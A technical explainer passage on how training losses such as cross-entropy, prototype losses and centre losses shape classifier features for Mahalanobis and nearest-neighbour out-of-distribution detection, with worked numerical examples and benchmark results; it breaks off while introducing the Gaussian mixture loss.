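# Training objectives that shape features for distance-based out-of-distribution detection, and their cost in accuracy

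## How distance-based detection of unfamiliar inputs works

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whatever image it receives. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes a network trained on certain types of skin lesion that receives, in the clinic, a picture of a different skin condition or of no lesion at all. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging such inputs, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. Distance-based detectors compare the network's internal representation of a new input with those of the training data, and flag the input if it lies far from them. Because the result depends on where training has put those representations, researchers have proposed many changes to the training loss to arrange them better. Some of these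 changes reduce classification accuracy.

### The classifier and its loss

A standard classifier has two parts. A deep feature extractor turns the input $x$ into a vector $h$, the features, which has 512 entries in a small network such as ResNet-18 and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50. A single linear layer then computes one score per class, the logit

$$z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and bias for class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

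$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The usual training loss follows from maximum likelihood. If the training examples are independent, the probability that the network assigns to all the correct labels together is the product of the individual probabilities $p_{y_i}(x_i)$. Maximising that product is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which is a sum, and dividing by the number of examples $N$ gives

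$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i).$$

The name cross-entropy comes from information theory, where the cross-entropy between a target distribution $q$ and a prediction $p$ is $-\sum_c q_c \log p_c$. A label puts all of $q$ on the correct class $y$, so the sum reduces to $-\log p_y$, the negative log-likelihood of that class. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is then 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

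This loss depends on the features only through the logits. It has no term for the distance between two feature vectors, so training only partly determines those distances.

### New classes and new appearances

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input as OOD when the score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Here, a higher score means a less familiar input. Detection methods differ in how they compute $S$.

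Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two ways. An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier belongs to a class absent from training, so no answer the network can give is right. A blurred photograph of a dog has changed only in appearance, and "dog" is still the right answer. Researchers call this second kind of change covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts the blurred dog as in-distribution and reserves "OOD" for new classes. Distance scores can't inherently distinguish the two cases, because blur can also move the features. Every current approach had serious trouble with the benchmark's "full-spectrum detection" setting, which adds corrupted and restyled in-distribution images to the test.

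Some new classes also resemble the old ones more closely than others do. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the training data only in class, and far-OOD datasets as those that also differ clearly in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects. The far-OOD datasets show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes.

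The labels near and far are relative to the training set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) sorted datasets into near, mid and far using distances in the feature space of CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, instead of grouping them by hand. SVHN was mid for networks trained on CIFAR and far for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet.

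### Two distance scores

The older of the two main scores comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They take a trained network, leave it unchanged, and compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features of each class. Then they pool the deviations from those means into one covariance matrix for all classes:

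$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to differences along directions in which the training features vary little. The formula is based on a model in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share the same covariance.

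Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian model, after a normality test on their own features had rejected it. Their nearest-neighbour (KNN) score first scales every feature vector to length one, $u = h/\lVert h\rVert$. It then measures the Euclidean distance from the new input to the $k$-th closest training example:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert.$$

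They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=1000$ for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, most with roughly 1,000 training images. Both scores are post-hoc, meaning they require a trained network and its training features but no retraining.

A two-dimensional example shows how the scores differ. Class A has four training points at $(-2,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, and class B has the same four points moved up by 6. The class means are $(0,0)$ and $(0,6)$. The shared covariance has variance 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, with no correlation. The test point is $(0,-3)$, on the side of class A away from class B.

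The test point's Euclidean distance to the nearest mean is 3. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is $0^2/2 + 3^2/0.5 = 18$ to class A and $9^2/0.5 = 162$ to class B, so its score is 18. A point at $(3,0)$ has the same Euclidean distance but a Mahalanobis score of only 4.5, because class A is wider in that direction. The nearest-neighbour distance here uses $k=2$ and omits the scaling to length one, because that scaling makes no sense for a cloud centred on the origin. The closest training point to the test point is $(0,-1)$, at distance 2, and the next closest are $(\pm2,0)$, at $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.61$.

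| Quantity | Training points of class A | Test point (0, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to nearest class mean | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 18 |
| Distance to second-nearest other training point | 2.24 | 3.61 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 24 to 48 | 72 |

The test point falls outside the training range on all three distances, by far the most clearly on Mahalanobis distance. The result also depends on $k$, because with $k=1$ the test point would score 2, no higher than the training points score against each other.

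The last row of the table shows the softmax. Lee and colleagues point out that if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the exact class probabilities are a softmax over linear logits. When the classes are equally common, the gap between the two logits is half the difference between the squared distances, here $(162-18)/2 = 72$. Each squared distance includes a term that grows as the input moves away from both classes, but this term is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the subtraction. The softmax therefore depends only on how much closer the input is to A than to B, and it assigns the test point to A with more certainty than any training example of A.

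### Softmax confidence as the rival score

The simplest detector uses that softmax output directly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, flagged inputs whose highest class probability was low. The probabilities themselves were misleading, since a network trained on handwritten digits assigned an average of 91% to its predicted class when the input was random noise. But real digits scored even higher, so ranking inputs by this probability separated noise from digits fairly well. A detector needs only the ranking, which is why softmax confidence has remained a serious competitor to the distance scores.

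### AUROC and FPR95 on a handful of scores

Suppose a distance detector scores twenty ID inputs and four OOD inputs. Seventeen of the ID inputs score below 3, and the other three score 4, 5 and 9. The OOD inputs score 3.5, 6, 8 and 12.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The 4 OOD inputs and 20 ID inputs form 80 pairs. The OOD input at 3.5 scores higher than 17 ID inputs, those at 6 and 8 each score higher than 19, and the one at 12 scores higher than all 20. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 75 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 93.75%. Random scores would give 50%.

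FPR95 instead uses one threshold, set to accept 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted, so lower is better. Here, a threshold just above 5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs. It also accepts one of the four OOD inputs, the one at 3.5, so FPR95 is 25%.

Papers define FPR95 in two ways. Sun and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positive class, as in the calculation above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so the threshold must catch 95% of OOD inputs, and false positives are ID inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, catching 95% of the four OOD inputs means catching all four. This takes a threshold below 3.5, which wrongly flags three of the twenty ID inputs, or 15%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that two papers can report different quantities as "FPR@95". AUROC is the same under either convention. From here on, FPR95 means the share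 of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. An engineer can set this threshold without any OOD data.

Even then, a detector that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence, on a CIFAR-10 network with a single threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. The same threshold also accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images and 50.9% of SVHN house-number images.

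The performance of distance scores also varies across OOD datasets. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) compared several scores on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. Averaged over four OOD datasets, FPR95 was 60.8% for softmax confidence, 36.4% for the Mahalanobis score and 33.7% for the nearest-neighbour score. But the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 ranged from 7.6% on iSUN to 85.9% on Places365, both scene datasets. Its result on Places365 was worse than the 62.6% for softmax confidence.

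Some of the early enthusiasm for the Mahalanobis score also came from results that relied on additions to it. When Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD data, the score alone accepted about 45% of OOD inputs, compared with 68% for softmax confidence. The rate fell below 4% only after they slightly perturbed each test image and combined distances from many layers.

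### The OpenOOD protocol

These differences made results hard to compare across papers, so Zhang and colleagues set up OpenOOD v1.5 to standardize the conditions. It has four standard ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. Each has its own near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, and the benchmark reports mean AUROC for each group. For CIFAR, the maintainers removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the ID classes. For ImageNet, where a thousand varied classes make resemblance hard to judge, they grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, and classed the harder ones as near-OOD.

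Researchers may tune a method's settings only on separate validation images, and the OOD validation images show classes that do not appear in the OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues list several earlier papers, including one by Lee and colleagues, whose methods were tuned on test samples. For the CIFAR sets and the 200-class subset, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 three times per method and report the mean and spread.

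The protocol reports ID accuracy, the share of ID test inputs that the network assigns to the correct class, alongside the detection figures. A post-hoc score does not change ID accuracy, but a changed loss can raise or lower it, so any claim for such a loss needs both numbers. However, the accuracy column is empty for two of the methods that train the feature extractor without a final linear layer. Also, on ImageNet-1K, where no official network was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing cross-entropy network for 30 epochs, which may understate how much a new loss would help or harm if used from the start.

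### Features trained for another purpose

A distance-based detector needs features that separate the training classes from everything else, but cross-entropy rewards features that separate those classes from one another. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. Training did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the dog features largely overlapped with the cat features. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

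Li and colleagues conclude that no simple fix exists for a network trained only on ID classes. As part of their evidence, they trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD examples to separate the two using features from ImageNet networks. The classifier still made errors on the harder datasets, and they call those errors irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a linear classifier has flat boundaries and distance scores produce curved ones, but a loss can only rearrange information that the features contain.

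Their other experiment showed more room for improvement. When they kept only the feature directions most useful for a given OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. The features therefore already contained much of the needed information, but directions irrelevant to the task had obscured it. However, the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

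Higher classification accuracy does not by itself ensure better detection. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet transformers on NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD set. Under the Mahalanobis score, the model with 87.1% ID accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while the model with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%. In the more accurate model, the shape of the feature distribution differed much more between classes, and feature lengths varied far more than a Gaussian model allows, both of which violate the score's assumptions. Scaling the features to length one before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 models. Sun and colleagues had already found this scaling indispensable for the nearest-neighbour score, because omitting it raised FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 points.

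The training loss can pull a scattered class together or move two classes apart. Rescaling after training can do neither, although it can correct feature lengths. Sun and colleagues applied their nearest-neighbour score to two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with cross-entropy and one with a supervised contrastive loss, which draws examples of the same class towards each other in feature space. Average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 29.2% with cross-entropy and 11.1% with the contrastive loss. The loss may not account for the whole gap, because the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs, compared with 100 for the cross-entropy network.

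## What cross-entropy training does and does not fix in feature space

Training moves feature vectors by following the gradient of the loss, so the gradient shows which movements cross-entropy causes directly. For one example with label $y$, the loss is

$$L = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_c$ is $p_c - q_c$, where $q_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Because $z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$, the chain rule gives

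$$\nabla_h L = \sum_c (p_c - q_c)\, w_c.$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the gradient is about $-0.33\,w_1 + 0.24\,w_2 + 0.09\,w_3$. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, towards $w_1$ and away from $w_2$ and $w_3$. The push away from $w_2$ is stronger because the second class has a higher logit than the third.

The probabilities sum to one and so do the labels, which means that the coefficients sum to zero. The gradient can therefore be rewritten using only differences between weight vectors:

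$$\nabla_h L = \sum_{c\neq y} p_c\,(w_c - w_y).$$

For $C$ classes these differences span at most $C-1$ dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 feature dimensions and ten classes, so the gradient lies in a space of at most 9 dimensions. Moving a feature vector along any of the remaining 503 directions changes every logit by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so the loss stays the same. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive 503 differently in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, as the dimension of the set of feature vectors on which all ten classes tie.

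Classification doesn't need most of these directions. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, reduced the feature dimension of a ResNet-18 to the number of classes and fixed the final layer before training, with no loss in test performance. The extra directions can still help with OOD detection. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, describe earlier detectors that split a feature vector into a part that produces the logits and a part that the final layer maps to zero. One of them, ViM, uses the length of the second part as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution.

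The formula covers only the direct pressure on the features. Training adjusts the weights of the feature extractor, which all examples share, so an update that moves features along the 9 directions usually shifts them along the others too. The 9 directions also turn during training, because the gradient with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c - q_c)\,h$, which moves each weight vector towards the features of its own class. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, also has a large effect on the remaining directions.

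### Two inputs with the same logits

In this example, two classes have weights $w_A = (1,0)$ and $w_B = (-1,0)$ and no biases, and the training features of class A centre on $(3,0)$. One OOD input has features $(3,0)$ and another has $(3,4)$. The table also gives the squared Mahalanobis distance for two possible vertical spreads of the training features, assuming the two coordinates are uncorrelated.

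| Quantity | OOD input at (3, 0) | OOD input at (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for A and B | 3 and −3 | 3 and −3 |
| Probability of A | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 3 | 3 |
| Euclidean distance to the centre of A | 0 | 4 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, vertical standard deviation 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, vertical standard deviation 0.5 | 0 | 64 |

No score computed from the logits can distinguish the two inputs, and a distance score can do so only if the class is narrow in the vertical direction. In two dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the training features averages 2, so the input at $(3,4)$ looks like an ordinary member of class A with the wide spread but is far outside the class with the narrow one. No distance score can detect the input at $(3,0)$, however tight the class is.

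Cross-entropy does not determine how spread out a class's features are. For a training example of class A at $(3,4)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is $0.0025 \times (-2, 0)$, or about $(-0.005, 0)$. Gradient descent moves the example slightly to the right, but not down towards the class centre.

This freedom matters a lot in real networks. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the Mahalanobis score did well on one transformer. Another transformer had the same architecture and pretrained starting point but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and image augmentation. It was slightly more accurate, but its FPR95 on NINCO was 69.8%, against 31.3% for the first, and its feature lengths varied much more.

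### Why logits keep growing

The cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified example is still above zero, and the network can lower it without changing any prediction. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) writes the logit vector as a length times a direction. Multiplying the length by a factor above one leaves the predicted class unchanged and raises its probability. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14, and multiplying them by five cuts it to 0.007. If the third class is correct, doubling raises the loss from 2.41 to 4.14. Training therefore favors longer logit vectors for correctly classified examples, which make up nearly all of the training set late in training.

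No finite weight vector brings the cross-entropy loss to zero. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) studies a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on fixed inputs that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. It proves that the weight vector grows without limit while its direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. The result changes with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in this setting as mostly growth in the weight vector's length, with a slow rotation towards that separator.

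Logit length also grows on inputs that the network never trained on. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average logit length rose for both CIFAR-10 images and SVHN house numbers. Their standard recipe included weight decay, so the usual amount of weight decay doesn't prevent this growth. A later family of losses fixes the length of the logits during training, so the network can't lower its loss by lengthening them.

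Larger logits can come from longer feature vectors or larger final-layer weights. Doubling every feature vector and halving every weight vector leaves the logits unchanged, so the loss alone does not set the scale of feature space. Uniform rescaling is harmless to the two main distance scores, because the Mahalanobis score divides by the training spread and the nearest-neighbour score rescales every vector to length one.

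Cross-entropy has no mechanism to even out differences in how much feature vectors grow. In the two-class example, the push on a training example has size 0.005 at $(3,0)$ and about 0.00001 at $(6,0)$. Examples stop moving wherever the push becomes negligible, which happens at different distances. An unscaled Mahalanobis score then reflects feature length as well as unfamiliarity.

### Neural collapse

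Measured features are often much more orderly than the gradient alone would suggest. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of networks on seven image datasets, well past the point where training accuracy reached almost 100%. They found that the features and the final layer approach a simple geometric arrangement, which they named neural collapse. Write $\mu_c$ for the mean feature of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ for the mean over all training features. Neural collapse has four properties:

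1. Within-class variation vanishes. The pooled covariance $\Sigma$ around the class means, the same matrix that the Mahalanobis score inverts, tends to zero.
2. The centred class means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with the angles as large as possible.
3. Each weight vector $w_c$ comes to point in the same direction as its centred class mean.
4. The network's prediction comes to match the class whose mean is nearest in Euclidean distance.

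The arrangement in the second property is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. Its standard form consists of the $C$ columns of

$$M^\star = \sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. Rotating or rescaling the whole set gives another such frame. Each column has length one, and any two have a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. No arrangement of $C$ equally spaced unit vectors can do better. If every pair has cosine $a$, their sum has squared length $C + C(C-1)a$, which cannot be negative, so $a$ cannot fall below $-1/(C-1)$. Two classes point in opposite directions and three form an equilateral triangle. Ten classes sit about 96.4° apart, and a thousand classes are almost at right angles. The frame occupies $C-1$ dimensions, matching the span of the weight differences.

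Centring is necessary here because a ResNet's features are averages of ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, so two class means can never be more than 90° apart when measured from the origin. The measured angles between classes under cross-entropy are often smaller than the ideal, which is one reason for using losses that explicitly spread the classes apart.

If the first property held exactly, it would remove the vertical spread in the two-class example, even though cross-entropy applies no vertical pull. Weight decay can supply that pull. Zhu and colleagues study a simplified model in which the feature vectors are free variables and the training objective penalises the squared lengths of both the features and the weights. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$ adds $\lambda h$ to the gradient, which at $(3,4)$ is $(3\lambda, 4\lambda)$. Cross-entropy opposes only the horizontal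 part, so the vertical coordinate shrinks to zero while the horizontal one settles where the two forces balance. In this model, all global minima are collapsed, and at every other stationary point there is a direction that lowers the objective. Without a penalty or constraint, the features can grow without bound.

Theorists have criticised the simplified model as too far from practice, because weight decay in a real network acts on the layers and affects the features only indirectly. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) close part of this gap in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that the best solutions of deep residual networks and transformers with weight regularisation are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. Their networks use layer normalisation, which fixes the length of the features, whereas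 a standard ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which leaves that length free. The theorem also describes only the best solutions, which training may not reach.

Collapse describes training data, but a detector's threshold is set on new ID inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images, and that in several other settings stronger collapse on the training set accompanied worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues had earlier found instead that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed, so the relation probably depends on the setting. Collapse also complicates the Mahalanobis score, because a covariance of exactly zero has no inverse, and near collapse the score depends on whatever small variation remains. Later experiments deliberately strengthen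 or weaken collapse to test its effect on detection.

### Where OOD features land

None of the four properties concerns OOD inputs. The loss sums over training examples only, so the position of an OOD input in feature space is a by-product of what the network learned for the known classes. Researchers have reported several patterns in where OOD inputs land.

One possibility is that OOD features lie between the clusters. Liu and Qin measured the distance from each feature vector to the decision boundaries of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, and found that ID features tended to lie farther from the boundaries than OOD features. But boundary distance depends only on the differences between the classes' weight vectors, so it doesn't change when a feature moves in a direction orthogonal to all of those differences, as the two inputs in the table show.

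Others have found OOD features near the origin. Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only two feature dimensions so that they could plot the features, and the SVHN images gathered around the origin. Two dimensions leave no spare directions for ten classes, so this result may not hold with 512. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) reports a similar tendency in an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. It attributes this to training, which pushes ID features outwards to form the simplex frame but does not push OOD features the same way. The pattern appeared long before full collapse. By epoch 50, a detector combining feature length with closeness to the class weight vector reached an AUROC of 94.4% against SVHN, compared with 91.3% for softmax confidence.

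*T2FNorm* (2023) offers the more mechanical explanation that the ReLU units of the last layers respond to patterns found in the training classes, so when those patterns are absent, the units stay at zero and the pooled feature vector is short. Consistent with this, *DAVIS* (2026) reports larger average and maximum activations for ID inputs than for OOD inputs in most feature dimensions. But *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) points out that unrecognisable or adversarial images can also activate these units strongly.

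Müller and Hein found the opposite pattern for natural images. On a range of ImageNet models, with and without pretraining on larger datasets, the NINCO images often had longer feature vectors than the ID images. Noise images and other simple synthetic inputs tended to have short feature vectors. Müller and Hein attribute the earlier reports mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time.

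A position near the origin does not guarantee detection either. One experiment multiplied the NINCO features of a large transformer by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. When the NINCO features were doubled in length, the Mahalanobis score detected every OOD image. When they were halved or set to zero, it detected none. The training features in that network varied so much in length that the origin counted as close to a class.

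Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported that OOD features concentrate around a single point, and used the distance from that point as a score. Ben Ammar and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer through training on CIFAR-10, and found that the mean of the OOD features became nearly orthogonal to the class means. However, individual OOD features can be far from orthogonal to the class means even when their average is orthogonal. Suppose two classes are centred at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, and half the OOD inputs land at $(3,4)$ and half at $(-3,4)$. The OOD mean is $(0,4)$, which is orthogonal to both class centres, but each input has a cosine of 0.6 with one of the centres and lies at a distance of 3 from the OOD mean.

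In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the dog features landed among the cat features, which fits none of these patterns. Cross-entropy does not guarantee that a new class's features will fall between the training clusters or near the origin, and they can fall inside a training class's cluster.

### Spread, spacing and length

Modifying the loss can change the spread within classes, the spacing between classes and the length of the feature vectors. The two-class example shows how each of these changes differs from plain cross-entropy.

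To reduce the spread, a loss can add the penalty $\tfrac12\lVert h-\mu_y\rVert^2$, where $\mu_y$ is the centre of the correct class. At $h=(3,4)$ the penalty's gradient is $(0,4)$, so gradient descent pulls $h$ vertically toward the centre, which cross-entropy does not do. The penalty acts in all 512 feature dimensions of a ResNet-18.

The distance between class centres matters relative to the spread within each class. With centres at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$ and a standard deviation of 1, an input at the origin lies three standard deviations from each centre. Moving the centres to $(\pm6,0)$ doubles this distance if the standard deviation stays at 1, but leaves it at three standard deviations if the standard deviation also doubles. Scaling the features doesn't change the angles between them, so many losses separate the classes by direction.

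Scaling the features and scaling the logits both control length, but they have different effects. If the network scales the features to length one before the final layer, $(3,0)$ becomes $(1,0)$ and $(3,4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their logits for class A are now 1 and 0.6, so reducing the vertical component lowers the loss. Scaling the logits instead leaves the two points indistinguishable to the loss, because their logits were already identical.

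## Losses built on distance to class centres

Adding a centre penalty to cross-entropy gives the network two measures of similarity. The penalty uses the Euclidean distance to a class centre, while the classifier uses the inner product with a weight vector. In *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) removed the final linear layer and classified by distance alone. Their network learns a vector $m_c$ for each class, called a prototype, and assigns an input to the class with the nearest prototype. Gradient descent trains the prototypes and the feature extractor together.

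To get probabilities, they use the negative squared distance, times a factor $\gamma$, as the logit:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{-\gamma\lVert h-m_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma\lVert h-m_j\rVert^2}}.$$

The loss is $-\log p_y$ as before, and they call it distance-based cross-entropy. A larger $\gamma$ makes the probabilities change more sharply with distance.

### Why most of the distance cancels

This loss looks as if it should pull every example towards its prototype. Expanding the square shows that it doesn't:

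$$-\gamma\lVert h-m_c\rVert^2 = -\gamma\lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\gamma\, m_c^\top h - \gamma\lVert m_c\rVert^2.$$

The term $-\gamma\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it. What remains is an ordinary linear logit with weight vector $2\gamma m_c$ and bias $-\gamma\lVert m_c\rVert^2$. The gradient with respect to the features is therefore the cross-entropy gradient again, with prototypes in place of weights:

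$$\nabla_h L = 2\gamma\sum_{c\neq y} p_c\,(m_c - m_y).$$

Like ordinary cross-entropy, the loss does not affect the 503 spare directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. In the other directions, gradient descent keeps pushing an example's features away from the other classes even after they have passed the example's own prototype.

A standard classifier can usually be converted into a distance-based one too, with essentially the same class probabilities. Adding the same vector to all prototypes changes the biases but not the differences between prototypes, and when there are more feature dimensions than classes, a suitable shift can reproduce almost any set of biases.

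Yang and colleagues derived the linear decision boundary themselves and saw its effect. They plotted two-dimensional MNIST features, and with the distance-based loss alone the classes were linearly separable but not compact. They therefore added a penalty on the distance to the correct prototype, which gives the total loss

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\lVert h-m_y\rVert^2.$$

Some papers call the added term the prototype loss. Others call it the centre loss, after an earlier face-recognition method that combined the same kind of penalty with ordinary cross-entropy. As $\lambda$, the weight on this term, increased, the classes became steadily tighter in plots of the features.

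### A worked example on a line

Suppose the features have one dimension, with prototypes at 0 and 4 and $\gamma = 0.1$. An example of the second class at 6 has squared distances of 36 and 4 to the two prototypes. The logit gap is $0.1\times(36-4)=3.2$, so the loss is $\log(1+e^{-3.2})\approx 0.040$. At 10 the squared distances are 100 and 36, the gap is 6.4, and the loss falls to about 0.002, even though the example is three times as far from its own prototype.

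| Loss | Example at 4 | Example at 6 | Example at 10 | Lowest loss at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based cross-entropy alone | 0.184 | 0.040 | 0.002 | no finite point |
| With centre weight 0.001 | 0.184 | 0.044 | 0.038 | 7.8 |
| With centre weight 0.01 | 0.184 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 5.8 |

Of the three examples, the one exactly on its prototype has the highest distance-based loss. A centre weight of 0.01 adds 0.04 at position 6 and 0.36 at position 10, so the nearer point now has the lower total. A weight of 0.001 adds 0.004 and 0.036, and the farther point still has the lower total. These settings are realistic. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) used a factor of 0.1 throughout and chose the centre weight by validation accuracy, settling on 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for CIFAR-100.

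The classification loss doesn't act on features along directions the classifier doesn't use, so even a centre loss with a weight of 0.001 can slowly pull a class together along those directions.

The worked example also keeps the prototypes fixed, but they move during training. The distance-based loss pulls the correct prototype towards a training example with a gradient of magnitude $2\gamma(1-p_y)\lVert h-m_y\rVert$. This is 0.016 for the example at 6 and 0.002 for the one at 10. A prototype follows its class, but the pull weakens as classification becomes confident, even if the example is far from the prototype.

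### Rejecting photographs with a digit classifier

To test detection, Yang and colleagues trained the prototype network on MNIST digits with both loss terms and used CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data. A standard network, scored by softmax confidence, rejected 57.5% of the photographs at a threshold that accepted 97.6% of the digits. The prototype network, scored by distance to the nearest prototype, rejected 99.99% of the photographs while accepting 99.2% of the digits.

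The prototype network did nearly as well when Yang and colleagues scored it by class probability, rejecting 98.7% of photographs while accepting 99.0% of digits. These probabilities are algebraically those of a linear softmax, so most of the improvement probably comes from the better arrangement of the features. But they did not apply a distance score to the standard network, so the results don't show how much the loss improves distance-based detection.

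The test was also easy, because photographs look nothing like handwritten digits. The network had only two feature dimensions for ten classes, so the differences between the prototypes already spanned the whole plane and left no spare directions for the centre term to tighten.

Distance-based cross-entropy did not reduce accuracy. A ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 classified 92.50% of test images correctly with ordinary cross-entropy, 92.60% with the distance-based version and 92.63% with the centre term added. On a dataset of 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, the full loss reached 97.58%, compared with a published 97.55% for softmax. The benefit was much larger with little data. When training used a tenth of the MNIST training images, accuracy was 97.8% with prototypes and 86.1% without. Using up to five prototypes per class did not improve on using one.

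### The Gaussian mixture loss

Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, reached a similar loss from a probability model. They assume that the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label, and the loss adds the likelihood of the features to the likelihood of the label:

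$$L = -\log p(y\mid h) - \lambda\log p(h\mid y).$$

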